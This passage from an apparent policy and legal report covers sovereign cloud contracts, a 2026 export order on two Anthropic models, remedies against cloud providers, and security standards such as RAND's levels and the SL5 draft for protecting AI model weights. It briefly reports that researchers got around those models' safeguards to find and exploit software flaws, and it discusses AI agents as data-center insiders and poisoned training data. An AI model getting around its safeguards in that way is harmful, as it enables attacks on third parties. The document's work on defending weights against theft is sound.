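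Rubio's comparison is fair for criminal warrants, because an independent judge has to approve each one. It is less convincing for Section 702, where the court approves a year's program without approving individual targets. He is probably also right that some European officials want to help European companies, but the legal risk is still real, and an earlier American action had already given Europeans another reason to worry.

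### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most advanced models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

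The Commerce Department acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method reportedly made it possible to use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

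On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June.

Officials used an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a license for specified exports. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about customers in China. It does not publish them, and they take effect without the public process that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

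The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Existing regulations also allow the department to require a license when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown raises several objections:

- A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had extended controls to model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.
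- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, so it is a poor basis for a restriction on every foreigner in the world.

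A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The objection about remote access seems especially strong, since companies had relied on the department's own opinions for years. The security concern also had some merit, given what the models could reportedly do. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it left the main legal questions open, and the government could try the same method again.

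The episode also added to European talk of an American "kill switch". *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rubio told diplomats in a cable of 16 July to counter the idea. According to the cable, the government has no "magic button", and pausing narrow uses of a technology is not the same as a kill switch. In this episode, customers lost access because the company obeyed a government letter, not because the government cut them off directly.

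### American weights in a region run by Europeans

No government is known to have applied such an order to weights in a sovereign cloud, so the likely consequences must be inferred. Suppose an American developer trains a model in the United States and keeps a copy in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and the Commerce Department then requires a license before any foreign person gets access to the model or its weights.

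The developer's European users would lose access wherever the servers were, unless they had licenses. Keeping the model in Brandenburg would preserve their access only if the developer and AWS were both willing to defy the US government.

Nearly all of AWS's staff for this cloud would be foreign persons under American export law, and the ESCA does not let AWS replace them with engineers in Seattle. An American citizen living in Berlin could satisfy both the ESCA and the order, but Amazon plans to hire only EU citizens for this cloud, so mainly dual citizens would qualify. There are surely too few of them to run a region, and excluding other Europeans by nationality could also break EU employment law.

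AWS would therefore have to argue that its technicians can run the servers without access to the weights. Ordinary export rules give that argument some support, because an inspection releases technology to a foreign person only if it reveals the technology, and AWS says its staff cannot read what is on a Nitro server. But the June order stretched those rules by treating even remote use of a model as a release of technology, so AWS's lawyers might prefer to stop the service until the company had a license.

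Stored weights would be safer if the developer encrypted them itself. Export regulations do not count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and stays out of certain countries, including China and Russia. End-to-end means nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it. External key management probably does not meet this test, because AWS's storage service receives a readable data key whenever someone opens a file. Encryption before upload could meet it, as long as no foreign person had the key. The developer could then keep a backup in Germany but could not use it there.

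A training run in the region would be the hardest case because the accelerators need readable weights for months, the developer's own team probably includes foreign researchers, and stopping suddenly would waste expensive computing time. A developer could agree with the provider in advance on what happens if an order arrives. For example, the provider might finish saving a checkpoint, leave the encrypted files in place and apply for a license, instead of deleting anything or reassigning the machines to another customer.

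European customers who host an American model in their own buildings already have a copy of the weights, and an order to the developer would not erase it. But a developer that protects its weights with confidential computing decides whether to release the decryption key each time a machine restarts. If its key server is in California, the US government could order it to stop releasing keys to foreign customers. The model would keep working until the next restart or repair, after which the customer could not decrypt the weights.

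## What a customer can do when a term is broken

When a provider breaks its contract, the AI developer has a legal claim but must prove it largely from the provider's records. How much the developer must prove depends on the wording of the clause.

### How firmly each clause binds

The ESCA's main commitments vary in strength. The table ranks four of them from firmest to weakest.

| Wording in the ESCA | Subject | What a customer would have to prove |
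|---|---|---|
| AWS "represents and warrants" | Only AWS's European staff run the cloud | One unqualified person did one of the listed jobs |
| Personnel outside the EU "do not have access" | Reaching content from abroad | Someone outside the EU could reach it |
| "Reasonable and appropriate measures" | Security | AWS did less than a careful provider would have done |
| "Is designed to operate independently" | Continuity | The design itself was inadequate |

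A customer can establish a breach of the staffing warranty without showing that AWS was careless or that anyone accessed its data. The warranty still applies even though the AWS Customer Agreement supplies the services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, because the ESCA prevails where the two agreements conflict.

The statement about access from abroad is in one way easier to disprove, because AWS adds that its staff outside the EU have no technical means of reaching content. A single successful login from Seattle would show that this was false, even if the engineer read nothing. But AWS could argue that it was only describing the cloud as it stood in December 2025, or that the general disclaimer still applies because the ESCA does not call this sentence a warranty. A court would probably reject both arguments, since customers buy the product because of such statements. A developer could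 avoid the dispute by having AWS put "represents and warrants" before the sentence.

A theft does not by itself breach AWS's security clause. To prove a breach, the customer would need expert witnesses to compare AWS's precautions with those of similar companies. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives a better basis for comparison, because it requires safeguards at least as rigorous as those CoreWeave uses for its own data and no weaker than the applicable industry standards.

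The first part of AWS's continuity clause is weak, because if the cloud failed a week after losing its connection to the rest of the world, AWS could reply that the design had been sound. A customer should base its claim on the later part, which says that European staff with the necessary knowledge "will" operate the services.

AWS can change the Customer Agreement at any time by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the services. A developer halfway through a training run can hardly stop using them. It is unclear whether AWS could change the ESCA in the same way. AWS could argue that the ESCA is part of the agreement it supplements, but a customer could answer that the ESCA has its own, narrower rules on change, such as 12 months' notice before most material changes to the German parent company's articles. A developer should sign a fixed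 copy of the terms and have AWS agree that only a signed document can amend them.

### Detecting a breach and getting the evidence

Suppose a developer trains a model in an AWS sovereign region, and an engineer in Seattle uses a German colleague's account to run commands on the servers. The training run continues normally. The developer's log of key requests does not show the engineer's location, and AWS's access records list the colleague as the user.

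An insider or a journalist is probably more likely than the customer to discover this kind of breach, as happened with Microsoft's digital escorts.

As soon as the developer suspects that a term has been broken, it should ask AWS in writing to preserve its records. The ESCA's security annex commits AWS to logging physical access, reviewing staff privileges every quarter and documenting changes to its network, so the developer can ask for these records by name. However, the annex gives customers no right to see them and does not specify how long AWS must keep them.

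The letter should also be a formal notice of breach. The Customer Agreement requires such a notice to be sent by fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified mail. An email to an account manager would not start the 30 days that AWS has to fix a serious breach before the customer may terminate.

The ESCA also gives customers a right to audit, which they exercise by instructing AWS to carry out its own audit. AWS chooses and pays an independent auditor, who examines AWS's security at least once a year against the ISO 27001 standard or an equivalent. A customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement can ask for the report. A developer that wants its own auditor to find out who logged in to 40 particular servers in March can ask AWS in writing, but if AWS declines, the developer's remedy is to terminate the agreement. The audit right comes from the annex on personal data,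 so AWS might refuse a request that concerned only weights.

Even governments struggle to get this evidence. Dudley and Burke found that for years Microsoft had failed to fully explain to federal reviewers how it protects sensitive data moving between servers.

A lawsuit can force a provider to hand over records, but which records a customer can get depends on where the case is heard. American courts let each side demand broad categories of documents, but AWS's standard agreement sends most disputes with American customers to arbitration, where document requests are usually narrower. The agreement requires European customers to sue in Luxembourg, where a claimant generally has to identify the documents it wants. That is difficult for a developer that does not know which logs exist, so it would be much better off if the provider had been sending it copies of the logs throughout the contract.

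### Showing a loss when nothing is missing

A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may have no visible loss to show a court. If a similar model appears on the market, the developer can test whether it shares unusual errors with the developer's model, but an intelligence service could run a stolen model in private for years.

The developer also has to prove that the breach caused the loss. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, except to the extent that AWS's breach caused it. OpenAI is similarly responsible for securing its own environment on CoreWeave's machines, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor caused the incident by breaching the agreed security standards. If an unauthorized technician entered the building in the same week that a criminal stole a developer's password, the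 developer would have to prove that the technician, not the stolen password, led to the loss.

A developer that proved all this might still recover little. AWS's standard agreement rules out compensation for "the value of your content" and for lost profits, which make up most of what a developer loses when someone steals its model. It also caps AWS's liability at the last 12 months' fees for the services involved. For EU customers, neither limit applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

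A more promising claim is that the customer paid for something it did not get. Suppose a cluster costs $110 million a year with limits on staff and would have cost $100 million without them. If the provider ignored the limits all year, the customer could claim the $10 million difference without proving theft. Providers rarely price a staffing term separately, so the customer should ask the provider to list that price in the order form.

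### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the developer has to show | Main weakness during a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | A breach, a loss and a link between them | Money arrives late and does not bring back the weights |
| Termination | A serious breach that the provider has not fixed in time | The developer loses its machines |
| Court order | A breach, or the threat of one, that money would not put right | It cannot reach an unknown thief |
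| Payment agreed in advance | An event that the contract names | The developer has to negotiate it before signing |
| Step-in right | An event that the contract names | The developer needs people who can run the cluster |

Damages work well when the customer can use the money to replace what it lost, but a developer whose weights are stolen cannot buy back control over who has them. Damages paid to the developer also would not help anyone else the theft might harm, such as victims of cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the model.

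Termination is a weak threat because the developer usually needs the machines more than the provider needs that particular customer. If the developer discovered a breach on day 30 of a 90-day training run, AWS would have until day 60 to fix it, and removing the engineer's account might be enough. The developer could send a 12-terabyte checkpoint to another provider in less than three hours at 10 gigabits per second, but finding 100,000 available accelerators would be much harder. By September 2025, OpenAI had contracts with CoreWeave worth up to about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025), and no customer could replace that much capacity in a month.

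The standard AWS agreement also takes away other ways for customers to put pressure on AWS. Customers have to pay their bills in full even while they have a claim against AWS, and they may not make public statements about the agreement or their use of the services. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

A court order is more useful while a run is in progress. In urgent cases, a judge can issue an order within days requiring a provider to lock out certain employees or preserve its logs. American and English courts usually order a company to perform a contract only if money would be an inadequate remedy, which is fairly easy to argue when the asset is a secret. They are reluctant to supervise a complicated service for months, so a narrow request has a better chance. Courts in civil-law countries such as Luxembourg are generally more willing to order performance. Despite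 the arbitration clause, American customers of AWS can go to court to stop the misuse of intellectual property, which should include weights that a developer has kept secret.

If a contract sets the payment for a breach in advance, the customer does not have to prove its loss. The AWS service terms of August 2025 let customers request a credit for any period when a service was unavailable, but they offer no similar credit for a period when the service was run by staff who did not meet the contract's requirements. A developer could negotiate one, but American courts will not enforce a sum that punishes the provider instead of estimating the customer's loss, and English courts reject sums out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest.

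CoreWeave has agreed to some consequences that take effect without a judge. If it suspends OpenAI's service, OpenAI generally owes no fees for what it does not receive. CoreWeave's contract with Meta lets Meta cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if Meta reasonably determines that CoreWeave has violated the agreement, or if CoreWeave fails to cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. This is close to what a developer needs, because Meta can act on suspicion. But Meta can cut off only what it controls, such as keys and passwords, and CoreWeave still owns the servers.

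A step-in right lets the customer, or a company it appoints, take over the service after a serious breach. That could keep a training run going on a campus built for one developer. The developer would need the administrators' passwords, licenses for the provider's software, trained staff and the landlord's permission to enter, so the parties would have to arrange these before signing. A step-in right is unrealistic in a shared cloud region, where taking over the management plane would give one customer power over all the others.

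### What the US government can do that a developer cannot

The US government has a much stronger remedy when a contractor uses staff who don't meet the contract's terms. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for payment. Billing for work while hiding a breach of an important contract term can count as a false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

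The clearest staffing case involved software for managing the Defense Department's telecommunications network. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) was the main contractor for DISA, the department's IT agency, and NetCracker was its subcontractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Netcracker Technology Corp. and Computer Sciences Corp. Agree to Settle*, NetCracker used employees without security clearances from 2008 to 2013, although it knew the contract required clearances. NetCracker paid $11.4 million and CSC paid $1.35 million. John Kingsley, the former NetCracker employee who brought the case, received $2,358,750, or 18.5% of the total. The settlement included no finding of liability.

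The case also shows how a loose staffing term can cause trouble. According to Nextgov's *Company That Used Russian Coders for Pentagon Project Strikes Deal* (2017), NetCracker believed it could use foreign staff abroad as long as they received no classified or sensitive information about the customer. A 2011 agreement put that understanding in writing. Defense One's *After exposing DISA data to Russia, contractor agrees to new security controls* (2017) reports that DISA agreed to the revised terms and that investigators later found project code on a server in Moscow.

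Officials concluded only after the project ended that the arrangement had made DISA less secure than it intended. According to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces Agreement with Netcracker for Enhanced Security Protocols*, a separate criminal investigation ended in 2017 with NetCracker denying wrongdoing, avoiding prosecution and accepting new limits on remote access. DISA would have been in a stronger position if the contract had clearly specified where the programmers could work.

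The Justice Department now uses the same law against contractors with poor cybersecurity. It reached seven such settlements in 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and takes the position that a company can be liable even if nobody has stolen any data. Recent cases include:

- Raytheon and Nightwing, $8.4 million in 2025. The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* concerns alleged failures between 2015 and 2021, before Nightwing acquired the business responsible.
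- Aero Turbine and its investor Gallant Capital, $1.75 million in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the allegations included giving a software company in Egypt unauthorized access to sensitive defense information.
- LOGZONE, $507,144 in June 2026. The company had given itself a perfect security score of 110, but a government audit in 2024 produced a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).
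- Honeywell Aerospace, about $2.04 million. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) concerns two company networks that allegedly fell short of the required standard. Honeywell admitted no liability.

The Honeywell agreement does not mention theft. It counts $972,628 as restitution, and the company paid 2.1 times that amount. The whistleblower received $375,823, more than four years after filing the lawsuit.

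Individuals can also face prosecution for lying about cloud security. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a contractor whose cloud platform served the US Army. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) lists charges of wire fraud, major government fraud and obstruction of federal audits. Prosecutors allege that she claimed the platform had security controls it lacked and told colleagues to hide its true state from assessors during tests and demonstrations.

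According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the indictment also alleges that an outside firm had warned her about more than 100 missing controls and other requirements. The case was still awaiting trial when the court issued that ruling in June 2026. If the allegations are true, a provider can defeat an independent audit by staging what the auditor sees.

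A private AI developer has no equivalent to the False Claims Act, which protects government money. Unlike the Justice Department, it cannot demand documents before suing, and the Act offers a provider's employees no reward for reporting a breach of a private contract. The developer could sue for fraud, but it would have to show that the provider knowingly lied and that the developer lost something by relying on the lie. Wire fraud law covers lies to private customers, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

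If a provider told the government the same lie, a whistleblower's lawsuit might expose it, but the developer would receive none of the money recovered. The developer therefore has to write its own substitutes for such a lawsuit into the contract.

### A weak staffing clause, rewritten

A provider might offer a clause like this:

> The provider will use commercially reasonable efforts to ensure that appropriately screened personnel operate the services.

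A developer would struggle to prove a breach, because "reasonable", "appropriately" and "operate" are all open to argument. A stronger version might read:

> The provider warrants that only people on the approved list will have access to the cluster. Access means entering the room, logging in, running commands, viewing data, or directing another person or an automated system to do any of these. This warranty covers subcontractors and equipment vendors. The provider will record every access, including the person's name, employer, location and commands, and send the record to the developer within five minutes. If a record is missing, the access counts as unauthorized unless the provider proves otherwise. The provider will telephone the developer within four hours of suspecting unauthorized access and send details in writing within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has taken data. If the law forbids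 this, the provider will give notice as soon as the law allows. After any unauthorized access, the provider will immediately block the person responsible and pay 2% of the monthly fee for each day on which the access occurred. The developer may pause its work without paying fees until the provider has fixed the weakness that allowed the access. After a second incident within 12 months, the developer may terminate the contract, and the provider will keep the cluster running at the same price for up to 180 days. Only a document signed by both parties can change this clause.

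The first paragraph replaces a promise of effort with a warranty, and a vague standard with a list that anyone can check. "Directing another person" covers digital escorts, and "an automated system" covers an engineer who instructs an AI agent. The contract still needs a separate rule for people who write ordinary software updates.

Under the second paragraph, the developer already has the evidence when a dispute begins. If a record is missing, the provider has to explain why. A dishonest provider could still send false records, but its employees would take a greater risk by falsifying them than by letting a log expire.

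The notice period in the third paragraph starts when the provider suspects a problem, so the provider cannot delay notice until an investigation confirms it. Notice after four hours is too late to stop a thief from copying the current weights, but the developer could still change its keys, check for other intruders and prevent the theft of later, better versions of the model.

The fourth paragraph gives the developer remedies without requiring it to prove a loss. On a contract worth $100 million a month, the provider would owe $2 million for each day of unauthorized access, or a little over half a day's fees. The parties should record how they estimated this sum, for example from the cost of an investigation and lost training time, so that it is easier to defend in court. The developer decides whether to pause, so a false alarm would not have to stop the run. The 180 days would give the developer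 time to finish a 90-day run and look for other machines, which makes its threat to leave more believable.

The last paragraph prevents the provider from weakening the clause by posting new terms on its website.

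## How the terms compare with security standards for AI training

Tighter wording makes a contract term easier to enforce, but it doesn't establish which precautions would stop a foreign intelligence service. AI security specialists have studied that question largely apart from the sovereign cloud market, and the measures they recommend overlap less than a buyer might expect with the terms on key custody, staff, location and hardware.

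### Five security levels

Much of this work starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, an established cloud provider's data center |
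| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guards, visitor logs, a central key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive operations |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on data leaving |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

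RAND meant the levels as a guide for security teams, so a provider cannot properly advertise a cloud as "SL3 compliant". Some of the ESCA's commitments, such as logging physical access, would count toward SL2. But a strong staff clause could not raise a whole cluster to a higher level, because attackers can choose among separate routes to the weights. RAND warns that extra spending on defending one route does not make up for a gap in another. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

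### One building and a narrow exit

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into a first set of requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together about 100 security specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies. Version 0.1 of the standard appeared in March 2026 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for AI developers close to automating their own research.

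The draft defines two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can span several sites, including offices, if encrypted links join them and every site meets the same physical standard. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, the only systems that handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building, and enclaves in different buildings may not connect over a network. Enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and engineers cannot write and try out programs there.

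Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft leaves the exact limit to each organization, but the arithmetic is simple. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model are 16 trillion bits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds:

16 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 500,000 bits per second

At that limit, a thief who used the whole connection unnoticed would need a year to copy the weights. The connection could carry about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, enough for roughly 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A developer that wanted to run 100,000 agents would have to send out far fewer tokens from each agent. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

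The developer should base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, because a thief could compress the model first. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16, a common way to shrink a finished model, would let the thief get a slightly worse copy out in three months.

Data too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. For a training run spread over several sites, couriers might have to carry drives between buildings once a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training infeasible, and list the security of long-distance links as an open question.

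This design conflicts with some products that providers sell as stronger protection. An isolated network cannot make the outside calls that external key management depends on, so the HSM would have to be inside the SL5 Network, perhaps at one of the developer's own offices. A key server that checks attestation would also have to be inside the network.

The provider's management plane raises a similar problem, because the cluster would need its own copy with its own staff. AWS has done part of this for its European region, but that region still serves customers over the internet, and its staff may work from home, whereas the SL5 draft requires even a technician's keyboard to be inside a physically protected zone.

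### Vetting, escorts and second signatures

The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, according to how close it comes to the weights and to critical systems. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. Further obligations build up with the level:

- Level 3 adds duties to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs.
- Level 4 adds interviews with the employee and with references, and notice of travel.
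- Level 5, for people with custody of the weights, adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves.

Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only people at level 5 may enter the protected zones without an escort, and anyone else, including a chip maker's technician, must be escorted by someone at level 5. Two authorized people must also be present at all times, which takes at least nine full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might need a dozen replacement parts a day, so its provider would have to qualify many of its own technicians for level 5 or pay level 5 staff to escort them.

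Sensitive operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a level 5 custodian. The system can enforce this by giving each person only part of a secret, so that neither can act alone.

A rough calculation shows how much a two-person rule could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose 100 people could each copy the weights alone, and a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting any one of them. If those chances are independent, the service has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one. If the theft takes two people, its chance of recruiting enough falls to 26%. If the developer also cuts the group to 20 people, it falls below 2%. Real recruitment is not independent, because the first recruit can help to find a second, so these figures overstate the benefit of the two-person rule. They still suggest that giving fewer people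 access greatly reduces the risk. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless a few dozen people at most had access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against this kind of attacker, even at level 5. A company cannot search intelligence files, and some state laws restrict what it may collect. In California, for example, an employee may demand a copy of an investigator's report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

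A national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists personnel vetting and data center security among the subjects of these partnerships. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings from vetting and send a developer only a recommendation on access. For a rented cluster, the vetting would have to cover the provider's technicians as well as the developer's researchers.

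### Where current accelerators fall short

Under the draft, accelerators should stay secure when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Data should enter and leave the accelerator encrypted and be readable only inside it. Each accelerator should store its keys where the host server cannot reach them, reject unsigned code, encrypt its links to other accelerators, and detect tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues judge that current products do not meet this standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on protected hardware in the server's main processor, so a weakness there can expose the GPU. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

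Even if each piece of code were checked separately, an attacker who controlled the server could run approved operations in an unusual order to move secret data somewhere readable. In one research design, the accelerator's firmware also checks the order of operations. Another option is to combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data. Changes to the chip itself take years, and a developer that rents hardware has to request them through its provider unless it buys enough capacity to influence the chip maker directly.

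### The NIST draft and the gap analysis

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson 2026), its first draft on the subject. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers computing, storage, user access and management systems, but leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to related work, so it is little help to a developer negotiating a staff clause.

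Guo and Tomlinson are more useful on what the provider can technically do. They warn about attacks on each server's baseboard management controller, and about accelerators that still hold one customer's data in memory when the next customer starts using them. They recommend confidential computing to keep data from others, including the data center's operators. For high-security sites, they mention limiting how fast data can enter and leave. They also want operators to be able to produce detailed reports on data residency, processing and administrative access, evidence that customers usually lack in a dispute.

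The draft is voluntary, and NIST took comments until 25 September. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that a final version could be incorporated into procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes operators' duties more. That emphasis would help a developer, which could cite a public standard instead of defending its own list of requirements.

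Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST's main catalog of controls, and asks where they fail to fit a training cluster. Its model case is a data center with one owner and one tenant. The think tank found the standards sound for ordinary data centers but not designed for AI training:

- Many standards rely on inspecting traffic at the edge of a network, while most of a cluster's traffic passes between accelerators, too fast for the usual tools.
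- An intruder in the management plane can spread through the whole cluster.
- A checkpoint is both a backup and a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do not protect it well enough.
- A small number of hardware suppliers leaves buyers with little bargaining power.

None of the six main gaps listed in the analysis concerns key custody or staff vetting. The analysis is still directly relevant to sovereign contracts, because the ESCA's annual audit uses ISO 27001 or an equivalent. An auditor could give AWS a clean report without examining the systems that matter most to a training run. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping the proven standards and adding requirements for AI clusters, as the SL5 draft does.

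### Why the promises and the standards differ

| Promise | What a sovereign or dedicated contract offers | What the SL5 draft asks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | A root key in the customer's HSM | Keys inside the accelerator, and two people to approve sensitive key operations | The contract protects stored files but not weights in use |
| Limits on staff | Tests of citizenship, residence, location or employer, with "reasonable" background checks | Five vetting levels, escorts, and two people present | The contract sets no depth of vetting and lets one person act alone |
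| Data residency | Storage, and sometimes processing, in a country or bloc | Each enclave in one building, with a hardware limit on data leaving | The contract covers many buildings and does not slow a thief down |
| Exclusive hardware | Servers or a site without other customers | An isolated network that runs only approved code in its enclaves | The provider's shared management plane still reaches the machines |

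Sovereign terms and AI security standards differ most in how they treat staff. Sovereign terms select staff by nationality and location, which suits a ministry that fears an order from the US government, but a spy agency would look for someone who already passes those tests. A French technician who lives in Berlin, works for AWS and has large gambling debts would fully satisfy the ESCA. Under the SL5 draft, an interview or a repeat check might uncover the debts. If it didn't, the technician would still need a corrupt colleague to help steal the weights, and the connection would be too slow to carry them out.

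The draft has no citizenship test, and it lists the screening of foreign citizens and of staff in international offices as an unsolved problem. Just Security defends judging people by their contacts and conduct, noting that American arms-export rules already screen some workers for regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a nationality rule would exclude many of the people who build the models. That argument is weaker for repair technicians, whom a provider can replace more easily.

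A sovereign location could make the stricter standard harder to meet. European privacy and employment law limits the background checks employers may run, so a developer might be less able to vet a technician thoroughly in Brandenburg than in Texas.

Technical limits also apply to AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count among the insiders in a data center because agents can act without a person directing each step. A provider that lets an agent repair servers can't run nationality or reference checks on it, but can require a person to approve the agent's riskier commands. A bandwidth limit also slows theft by an agent as much as theft by a person.

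### Cost, speed and feasibility

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies will not spend enough by themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that invests alone falls behind its rivals. The sum is large but not out of proportion to the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American data center companies plan to invest. IAPS adds that security features cost less to build into a new facility than to add to a finished one. The best reason for the government to fund protection for private companies' models is that a stolen model could harm people who never did business with the developer.

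Researchers may object more to the delay than to the expense, because signing all code and banning live experiments on the weights would slow daily work. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them highly effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought them useless and harmful. Anthropic's experience since then gives some support to the first group. In May 2025 it announced early limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, and it has kept releasing models, though those limits were presumably much looser than the SL5 draft would require.

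To address concerns about speed, the SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow anyone down. This answers the objection only for the preparation period, because once a developer switched, its researchers would face all the restrictions, probably when competition was fiercest. The draft eases the restrictions by allowing quick experiments elsewhere in the SL5 Network, where AI models can run code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as that code stays in a confined environment.

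Feasibility is the hardest objection to answer. The draft depends on chips that manufacturers do not yet sell and on vetting that companies may not be able to do. It also requires developers to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks, although nobody has a reliable way to catch those planted by a skilled attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

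A developer can benefit from parts of SL5 without meeting all of it. Bandwidth limits, two-person rules and separate management networks work with today's accelerators, and each makes theft slower or riskier. They protect a developer's research ideas much less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of these ideas away. Careful vetting matters more against such leaks than any limit on the network.

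Even a fully built SL5 site would need someone to certify it. The draft lets an organization's own security chief or site manager do so, but raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance. For a rented cluster, the developer should not leave certification to the provider.

### What AI developers have asked of compute partners

AI developers have published little about the security they require from the companies that run their machines. In May 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators whose identity can be verified and that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, networks that can operate disconnected from the internet, and stricter physical controls in data centers, such as two-person rules and bans on bringing in storage devices. These measures closely resemble the requirements in the SL5 draft, but OpenAI presented them as goals for the industry and did not say which ones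 its providers had to meet. The main text of its contract with CoreWeave contains no two-person rule or bandwidth limit.

Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 dealt with partners more directly. At the policy's third security level, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the required standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. But outsiders could not see what Anthropic asked of Amazon or Google.

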